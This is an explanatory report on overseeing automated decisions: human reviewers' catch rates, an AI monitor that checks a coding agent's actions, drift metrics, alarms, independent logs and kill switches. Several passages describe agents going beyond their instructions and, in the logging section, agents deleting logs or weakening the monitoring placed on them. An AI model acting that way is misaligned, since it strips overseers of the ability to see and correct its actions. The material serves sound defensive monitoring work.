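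Two teams could have raised the alarm. The one that usually watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate them. While European markets fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team did not send an email about the problem until 09:31. By then the trader had noticed that the firm's holdings looked wrong and, after several attempts, had cancelled the order at 09:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

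Only the trader knew that the order should have been for $58 million. A warning window that asked the trader to retype the intended value, and compared it with the order, would probably have exposed the mistake, but the trader could click "OK" on the actual warnings without making that comparison. The sequence in which staff see alerts also matters. After an error in 2018, Citigroup had recognised that its monitoring software should rank alerts by order size, because staff were working through them one after another.

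Even the missing hard block would have been a crude safeguard, because a $4 billion limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. An order 50 times too large would have passed. How well a hard block works also depends on who can change it. The PRA found that traders in another part of the firm had changed a maximum-value setting 985 times in just over a year without the required approval.

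Citigroup introduced the $4 billion block on the European desk 11 days after the incident. It also cut the limit for an individual order from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Why people approve wrong decisions

People often rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

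The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

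Sometimes the reviewer sees the error but has reasons to let it pass. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

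Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, lists signs that a human check is only a rubber stamp. One is lack of time. European border guards, for example, have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Another is high legal liability for the reviewer, which may mean that the person is there mainly to take the blame. Wagner also suspects a rubber stamp when the reviewer hardly ever disagrees with the machine.

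How often reviewers agree with a system is an unreliable sign of whether they are checking it properly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and agrees with the system 99% of the time. Someone who rejects 50 decisions at random agrees only 95% of the time, yet catches an average of just 0.5 of the 10 errors. EDPS reports that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were checking it properly. To find out, someone has to give reviewers cases with known errors.

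### Anthropic's comparison of people with an automated check

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it changed how Claude Code asks for permission. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and the user is no longer asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

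A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a project they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode refused 937 of the same commands (89%).

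| | Auto mode caught it | Auto mode missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 |

Together, auto mode and the testers would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. A second check helps most when it catches errors the first one misses, but the testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

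The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change.

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. These figures don't measure how often people catch mistakes, since most single actions are harmless and people may reject a plan simply because they want something else. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with an occasional proposal that needs judgement than with a stream of small requests.

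At a catch rate of 13.6%, approval is no longer worthwhile for the bank that closes accounts automatically. With the cost model's other figures unchanged, approval prevents £2.72 of harm per decision. Subtracting £3 for the reviewer and about £0.40 for wrongful blocks leaves a loss of about £0.68. At the 80% catch rate originally assumed, approval was worth £12.60 per decision.

The bank would break even at a catch rate of about 17%, roughly what the testers achieved early in their sessions. At 5% it would lose about £2.40 per decision. But the testers were approving computer commands, not reviewing account closures, so we can't use their results to predict how bank staff would do.

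The experiment may make people look worse than they are, because nobody's own files were at risk and paid testers may click through requests faster than a programmer would on a project they care about. Anthropic, which sells the product, supports the result with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

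### How the automated check works and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and gives earlier results, from March 2026. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead unchecked. For most other actions, a model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

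Anthropic tried this two-stage check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the check missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true figure for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

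In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the model may treat that request as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users could catch this error, because they know what they meant, if they were asked rarely enough to pay attention. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

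Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the actions a check blocks can be harmless, because harmful actions are rare. If an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and 10 dangerous ones, the check will stop about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the ordinary ones, so five out of six blocks will be mistakes. These mistakes matter little in Claude Code, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. At a bank, if the check wrongly stopped an agent from closing a fraudster's account, the account could stay open until somebody looked at it.

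Where Article 22 of the GDPR requires a human to review a decision, the bank also can't replace its reviewers with a program. A second automated check doesn't count as human review, however many errors it catches.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents based on this assumption. Twenty of them restrict or regulate decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

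Green finds little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. US judges often depart from defendants' risk scores, but they frequently do so to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

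Green also claims that an ineffective safeguard does harm of its own, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green considers this circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, judges have to be able to recognise its mistakes.

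Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. In the first stage, the agency has to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be banned outright, and the more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the stronger the case for leaving it to people. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it has to show that the oversight works, ideally through experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. In the second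 stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve it.

The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on human approval, and this applies equally well to a company. A bank that names human approval as a safeguard should be able to say how many errors its reviewers catch. The requirement for public approval is harder to apply to a private firm, although an independent risk department could play a similar role. Written justifications can also become an empty formality, just as reviewers' approvals can, and Green does not show that such reports improve decisions.

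Green accepts that better-designed reviews might help, for instance if people make a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system acceptable. Under Robodebt, staff who checked every calculation without error would still have sent out unlawful debt notices.

### A case in which reviewers corrected the system

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case where people did better. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they used a tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. The tool recommended investigating the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

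The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, making some scores too high or too low. This created a natural experiment, because the researchers could recalculate what each score should have been. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The staff had information that the score left out. They had heard the caller describe the situation and could look up the family's records themselves. The county had also told them to treat the score as one consideration among several. Anthropic's testers had much less information, because they were judging commands in a practice project they had no stake in.

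The evidence is limited because many of the errors were small and the researchers compared each score with the one the tool should have shown, not with what later happened to the child. Someone who ignored a wrong score therefore did not necessarily make the right decision. Green mentions this study as an exception and cites another in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Still, the first study weakens the common objection that people can't usefully check a system that predicts better than they do, because a reviewer who knows something the system doesn't can correct some of its errors.

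### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need enough time for each case, and few enough cases to stay alert. An organisation that can't afford 42 reviewers should send them fewer decisions instead of giving them fewer seconds for each one. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies this idea to social science research done with AI. Code runs the routine checks, and a researcher approves the work at a few points that require judgement. The researcher does this before seeing the results, so a welcome answer can't sway the decision. The study did not measure how carefully people reviewed the work, so it supports the overall design more than any claim about reviewers.

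Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. At the bank, an employee could read the customer's recent transactions and any explanation they gave, write down a provisional decision, and only then see the software's recommendation. This takes longer than clicking "approve", which is another reason to send reviewers fewer cases. The screen should show the most important fact first, which for Citigroup's trader was the total value of the order.

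The authority to refuse is of little use if refusing is difficult or risky. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written report, tired reviewers will approve. The bank could ask for one sentence of explanation for either decision. It should also make sure nobody's bonus or performance target depends on how many closures they approve. EDPS adds that reviewers must be able to override a system without fearing consequences from their employer.

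None of this guarantees that reviewers will notice errors, so the organisation has to measure how often they do. Airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally adds a fictional weapon or bomb to an X-ray image. The screener then learns immediately whether they found it. The EDPS recommends similar exercises to measure and maintain the attention of people who oversee automated decisions.

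The bank could mix 100 wrongful closures from its past records into the reviewers' queue over several months, after making sure that none of them can take effect. If reviewers catch 80, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted cases need to be as varied and subtle as real errors, or the test will overstate the catch rate. Because a reviewer who blocks every closure would catch every error, the bank should also count how many correct closures the reviewers block.

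A second reviewer can help if the first one misses too many errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, but two who each catch 13.6% would together catch only about 25%, for twice the work of one reviewer. EDPS notes that the second reviewer can either review the first one's decision or judge the case separately without seeing it. Separate judgements are better for catching errors, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a closure has one more reason to agree.

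## Monitoring with metrics, dashboards and alarms

However well an organisation checks individual decisions, some wrong ones will take effect. To find patterns in these errors, staff calculate metrics from many decisions, compare these with the values they expect, and set alarms for values that need a response. The harm this prevents depends largely on how soon the metrics change after a fault begins.

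### What to measure

The earliest metrics are usually the hardest to interpret. A bank can see within minutes that the incomes on its loan applications have fallen, but the cause could be a faulty data feed or an advertising campaign aimed at students. It can't be certain that a loan was a mistake until the borrower stops paying.

| What the bank measures | When the figure arrives | A fault it would miss |
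|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the average income on applications | Minutes | The wrong cut-off applied to correct data |
| Decisions, such as the approval rate | Minutes | Wrong approvals that balance wrong refusals |
| Overrides, the share of the system's decisions that loan officers change | Hours to days | Errors that officers don't notice or never see |
| Complaints per 1,000 refusals | Days to weeks | Harm that applicants don't know about |
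| Outcomes, such as loans 90 days overdue | Four months or more | Refused applicants who would have repaid |
| Any of these, split by group | As late as the figure itself | Bias in the thing measured |

*Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, considers the override rate particularly informative. A high rate may mean that the system is often wrong and staff have noticed, or that the system is right but presents its advice badly. The two problems need different remedies, and neither appears in a test of the model's accuracy. A low rate is also hard to interpret unless the bank measures its officers' catch rate.

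Complaints are easy to count, but the people who complain are not typical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports one practitioner's view that most people ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users answer them. Other people don't know that they can report a problem. The bank should therefore investigate when complaints rise, but should not take a low number as proof that there are no problems.

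*Evaluation and Monitoring* divides metrics into technical (such as accuracy), operational (such as overrides) and outcome metrics. According to the guide, the most common failure is to monitor only technical metrics. It suggests checking overrides weekly or monthly, and outcomes quarterly or yearly. These intervals may suit a tool that advises a doctor, but they are too long for software that acts alone. The retailer's duplicate refunds, for example, cost £600 an hour, so its staff need at least a daily total.

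### Drift

Drift can make a system worse even if nobody changes it. It is a change over time in the cases the system receives, or in how those cases relate to the outcomes the system predicts.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* calls the first kind covariate drift. At the bank, a new advertisement might cause it by attracting many self-employed applicants, whose incomes vary more than those of the borrowers in the training data. The second kind is concept drift. In a recession, applicants may look the same on paper as before, but of those with an estimated 92% chance of repaying, only 88% now do. The bank loses an average of $200 on each of these loans, although its input and decision metrics have not changed. The guide counts broken data feeds as a third kind of drift. They are the easiest to repair because they have a technical cause, but they are also easy to overlook.

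Lenders often measure the first kind with the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands, for example by income, and compare each band's current share of applicants, *a*, with its share when they tested the model, *e*. The index adds up the following quantity for all the bands:

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

The result is zero if the shares have not changed. By convention, lenders treat a value below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one. Suppose 30% of the bank's applicants used to have low incomes, 50% middle incomes and 20% high incomes. If the shares become 40%, 45% and 15%, the index is about 0.05. If a faulty feed supplies monthly instead of annual incomes, the shares might become 95%, 4% and 1%, which gives an index of about 2.5.

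A high value shows that the applicants or the data have changed, but the model may still handle the new cases well. A low value doesn't rule out concept drift, which staff can confirm only by comparing predictions with outcomes. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes how the COVID-19 pandemic changed patients, treatments and record-keeping so much that many clinical models no longer fitted the hospitals that used them, though the models went on producing predictions with the same apparent confidence. Retraining on data from before such a change doesn't help. Until new outcomes arrive, the bank can raise its cut-off or send more cases to loan officers.

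A comparison with last month also can't reveal a system that was poor from the start. The guide gives the example of a model from the software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One measure of its accuracy is the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 on their own patients. Hundreds of health systems had installed the model before the researchers published that result. A chart of the model's monthly accuracy at Michigan might have been flat, so to notice the problem, the hospital needed a baseline, a figure for how well the model ought to perform there.

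### Averages that hide a group

An overall error rate can look normal even when errors rise sharply for one group. Suppose 5% of the retailer's customers pay with a new type of card, and the error rate on their refund claims rises from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises to only 2.5%. A random sample of 200 decisions will include about ten of these customers and, on average, 1.2 errors in their claims. If staff instead check 200 decisions from this group alone, they will find about 24 errors, compared with the usual four.

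The retailer can take such a sample only if it already suspects a problem in that group. It could compare results for every type of card, region and age band, but with 100 comparisons, several will look bad by chance. A sensible approach is to choose in advance which groups to compare, including those that the law protects and those whose data or treatment differs, and to take a fresh sample before acting on a surprising result.

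### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Splitting results by group works only if the organisation measures the right thing. The US healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs would have passed a check for equal accuracy between racial groups, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

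The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost made them look healthier than they were. The researchers simulated removing the gap in health by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

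The override rate would not have exposed the problem either. The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45% of scores, so doctors had many chances to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data to see how much the choice of proxy mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% in one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second model was still fairly good at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. Models trained on different proxies can therefore look almost equally accurate on a chart and still select quite different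 people.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That was a good result for one product, but Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate's finance committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. Obermeyer wants public health programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict, so that nobody can sell a forecast of cost as a forecast of need.

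A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, found that its method could identify the less biased outcome using data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. An organisation might therefore be able to test its proxy early and with little data. But the method compared outcomes already in the dataset, so someone must have recorded a better measure than cost.

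### Targets that distort behaviour

A metric often becomes less trustworthy when people's pay or reputation depends on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the retailer tells its refund team to reduce complaints from 80 a week to below 50. The team could refuse fewer honest claims, or it could move the complaint form behind three menus. Either could bring the number down to 45, and the dashboard wouldn't show which one the team had done.

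The retailer can protect itself by adding a second measure that the team can't influence as easily, such as the share of wrong decisions in its random sample of reinvestigated refusals. If complaints fall while that share stays the same, the system has probably not improved.

Organisations also tend to measure whatever they already have data on, which researchers call the streetlight effect. The refund system records response time automatically, so that figure will appear on a dashboard long before anyone works out how many honest customers gave up on a claim.

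### Zillow and the outcomes that came too late

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes to renovate and resell, using an algorithm and specialist analysts to set its offers. According to Fortune (2021), chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the business depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow would therefore not learn whether it had overpaid for a house until months later, after buying many more.

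In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). At that rate of about 105 purchases a day, a pricing fault that took 90 days to show in sale prices would affect about 9,500 homes.

On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. That was roughly $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. Zillow Group (2021) told investors on a call that these losses would come mainly from homes it had already agreed to buy. Turning off the pricing software would not have cancelled those contracts.

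The company did set a limit, aiming to keep the average result on its homes within two percentage points of breaking even. It made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Managers rarely treat a profit as an alarm, but the second-quarter profit was almost three times the limit and showed that the forecasts were badly wrong one quarter before the losses appeared. An alarm on forecast error should therefore fire when results are much better than forecast as well as when they are much worse.

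Asking prices could have given another early warning, because a seller sets them before a sale. On 31 October 2021, the investment firm KeyBanc reported that Zillow was offering many of its homes for less than it had paid, according to court orders attached to a later petition (Zillow Group, 2026). Zillow had this information before anyone else, since it chose both prices.

The same orders summarise a lawsuit in which shareholders claim that a target of buying 5,000 homes a month distorted Zillow's purchases. Zillow was falling behind its competitors, and the shareholders allege that it let purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They say Zillow publicly attributed the growth to better pricing models and strong demand.

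The orders don't decide whether these allegations are true. An appeals court ruled in September 2025 that the shareholders could sue as a group, and the docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that Zillow asked the US Supreme Court in June 2026 to review the case. If the shareholders are right, the rise in purchases that looked like success came partly from paying too much. A chart of the gap between the algorithm's price and the final offer would then have shown this on the first day.

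### How long an alarm takes to fire

Even when staff can recognise errors immediately, they need time to distinguish a fault from random variation. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and normally gets 2% of them wrong. A fault raises the error rate to 3%, adding 100 errors a day. Staff check 200 random decisions daily and raise an alarm if they find at least 10 errors.

They expect to find four errors on a normal day and six after the fault begins, but the number varies by chance. If they check *n* decisions and the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding exactly *i* errors is:

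C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* decisions out of *n*. Adding up the chances for 10 or more errors gives 8.1% at the higher error rate. The alarm therefore takes about 12 days on average (1 ÷ 0.081) to go off, and the system makes about 1,200 extra errors in that time. At the normal error rate the chance is 0.75%, so a false alarm occurs about every 134 days.

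| Decisions checked per day | Alarm rule | Average time to detect the fault | Extra errors by then | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 errors in a day | 12.4 days | 1,240 | 134 days |
| 200 | 8 errors in a day | 3.9 days | 390 | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 34 errors in a day | 4.0 days | 400 | 410 days |
| 200 | Cumulative sum of 8 | 7.8 days | 780 | 185 days |

If the limit is lowered from 10 errors to eight, staff find the fault three times as fast but face a false alarm about every three weeks. Checking 1,000 decisions a day with a limit of 34 errors is equally fast and produces far fewer false alarms, but at £3 a check it costs an extra £2,400 a day, or £876,000 a year. If each error does £50 of harm, the larger sample saves about £42,000 per fault, so it would take about 21 such faults a year to cover the extra cost. If the errors are wrongful account closures,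 which do £2,000 of harm each, one such fault a year would be enough.

The last row of the table uses a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. With a daily limit, staff judge each day's count separately, so they can find six or seven errors a day for weeks without raising an alarm. With a CUSUM chart, they keep a running total. Each day they add the number of errors found and subtract five, which is halfway between the four they normally expect and the six they would expect after the fault. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They raise an alarm when the total reaches eight.

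Each day, staff add the number of errors they find to a running total and subtract 5. On normal days they subtract more than they add, so the total stays near zero. After the fault begins, the total rises by an average of one a day. If staff find 6, 7, 5, 8, 4, 7 and 6 errors in the first week, the total goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 5, 7, 8. The alarm fires on the seventh day, although no day's count reached 10.

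If the total is zero when the fault begins, this method takes 7.8 days on average to detect it. It is faster than the daily limit of 10, gives fewer false alarms and needs no extra checking. If a large fault raised the error rate to 10%, staff would find about 20 errors on the first day, enough to trigger either alarm.

All these figures hold only if the checkers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, a true error rate of 3% is measured as 2.4%. The chance of finding at least 10 errors on a given day drops to 2.4%, and the average delay grows from 12 days to 42. The organisation should therefore base its limits on the number of errors its checkers find in normal weeks.

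Late outcomes add a much longer delay. If staff can recognise an error only from an outcome that takes 90 days to appear, the fault causes 9,000 more errors before any alarm can go off. Checking 1,000 decisions instead of 200 then reduces total errors only from about 10,200 to 9,400. An organisation in this position gains more from finding an earlier sign of trouble, such as a first missed payment, than from checking more outcomes.

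False alarms also become more frequent as metrics are added. One alarm that misfires every 134 days is tolerable, but a dashboard with 20 similar and unrelated alarms produces a false one about every week. Staff may then ignore alerts or filter them out, as one of Citigroup's monitoring teams had done before its trading error. It is usually better to set alarms only on a few metrics that would justify stopping the system, and to review the others weekly.

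### How organisations monitor AI in practice

The best recent evidence on monitoring practice comes from a March 2026 report that Rao and colleagues wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

Participants were often unsure what to measure. Some asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a correction or review. Many organisations also lack a reliable set of correct answers to compare a system's output with, because such answers arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly. Without a plan, an organisation may detect a fault quickly and still leave it uncorrected for days.

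Other problems come from how organisations work. Suppliers add features to existing AI products faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer can't see. Monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to read the outputs, and customers may not want to pay for it. A growing number of commercial and free tools can collect the figures, but participants didn't know which ones had been assessed.

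The report collects problems that practitioners and researchers raised, mostly about generative AI. It doesn't measure how many organisations have each problem, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring are probably more interested in it than most. If even they lack baselines and response plans, other organisations are unlikely to be better prepared.

### What a dashboard has to show

A dashboard can display a fault for hours without anyone acting on it. Before its trading losses in 2012, Knight Capital had a screen that showed the firm's holdings but did not show their limits or raise alarms. Staff had to remember each limit to see that the firm had exceeded it.

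To help people act, a dashboard should show four things beside each important figure. An hour after the faulty income feed started on Monday morning, the bank's dashboard might show the following.

| Element | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|
| Value and limit | 3 of the last 25 applications approved; alarm at 10 or fewer |
| Age of the data | Includes applications up to 09:58 today |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending, with a phone number and a deputy |
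| Permitted response | The duty analyst may hold the evening post immediately; only the owner may release it |

The bank normally approves about 70% of applications, which is 17 or 18 in a batch of 25. It would approve 10 or fewer by chance in less than 0.2% of batches, so false alarms would be rare. With this alarm, the analyst could have held the letters on Monday instead of noticing the fault on Thursday, after 600 had gone out.

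The age of the data matters because figures on the same screen may describe different periods. The approval rate covers the last hour, but the default rate may describe loans from last year. A manager who sees both in green could wrongly conclude that today's loans are sound. Showing the age also reveals when a feed has stopped, since its last value may otherwise stay on the screen unnoticed for days.

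The permitted response authorises the analyst to act and limits what the analyst can do. A junior employee should be allowed to take actions that are easy to reverse. For example, the analyst could hold the post for an evening, which does the bank little harm, but may need the owner's approval to stop all lending.

People also need to know what to look for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or to concentrate on borderline grades, and they asked for a clear description of their responsibilities.

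The workshops were small and didn't establish which approach catches the most errors, but they suggest that the bank's dashboard should direct the analyst to particular cases, such as the 22 applications the system has just refused. Opening just two or three would reveal annual salaries of $4,000.

### Keeping logs independent of the system

Metrics can be misleading if the records behind them are inaccurate. If a system writes its own log, one fault can make both its decisions and its records wrong. For example, refund software that pays some customers twice may record each refund only once, because the error occurs after the software writes the entry. Every metric that staff calculate from that log will look normal.

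The retailer can find the fault by comparing the log with the payment company's records, which show the money that actually moved. Suppose the refund system recorded 1,440 refunds yesterday and the payment company made 1,728. The difference of 288 is a clear sign of duplicate payments, and staff can see it without judging any claims. Whenever possible, an organisation should take its records from the point where decisions take effect, such as the payment company, the mail server or the customer account database.

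An AI agent with broad access may also be able to change the log or turn off the monitoring. It may do this without a hostile motive. For example, an agent freeing up disk space may delete old log files, and one speeding up a program may remove the code that records its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

The log should record what the agent did through each tool, rather than the agent's own account of its work. It should be on a separate system that the agent can't access. The people who run the agent should be able to read the entries but not edit or delete them.

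Independent logs are harder to set up when an agent works across several companies' systems. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across machines, and that communication delays make it hard to reconstruct what several agents were doing at one moment. The entries are easier to match later if each task has an identification number that every system records along with the time. Logs may also contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent, so it has to decide in advance who may read them and how long to keep them.

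Finally, the separate system should raise an alarm if entries stop arriving. The refund system normally handles about 60 claims an hour, so ten minutes without an entry would almost never happen by chance. Either the refund system has stopped, or it is still paying refunds that nobody is recording.

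## Stopping the system with a kill switch

An alarm doesn't stop the fault that set it off, so duplicate refunds go on costing £600 an hour while the retailer's staff work out why their payment company has made more refunds than the log contains. A kill switch can stop the duplicates, but each of the four ways to stop a system leaves part of the problem in place.

| Action | What happens at the retailer | What it leaves in place |
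|---|---|---|
| Pausing new decisions | The software stops deciding claims, and new ones wait | Refunds it has already approved |
| Cancelling pending actions | The payment company removes refunds from its queue | The fault that produced them |
| Withdrawing access | The retailer revokes the software's permission to pay refunds | Past payments, and other programs with their own permission |
| Restoring an earlier version | Last month's software decides new claims | Wrong decisions already made, and any fault outside the software |

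The retailer would normally pause the system first, because a pause is quick and easy to reverse. It can then cancel whatever is still queued, and withdraw the system's access if it doubts that the pause will hold. Restoring an earlier version should come last, because it lets the system make decisions again, perhaps before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital restored an earlier version of its software before pausing anything. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published its findings on the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

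Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which had counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, which would then keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

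In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg code, but a technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders. Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

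Senior staff saw large holdings building up as soon as the market opened. But their screen showed no limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and had no connection to the router that could stop orders. The account on the screen also mixed holdings from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the holdings had come from.

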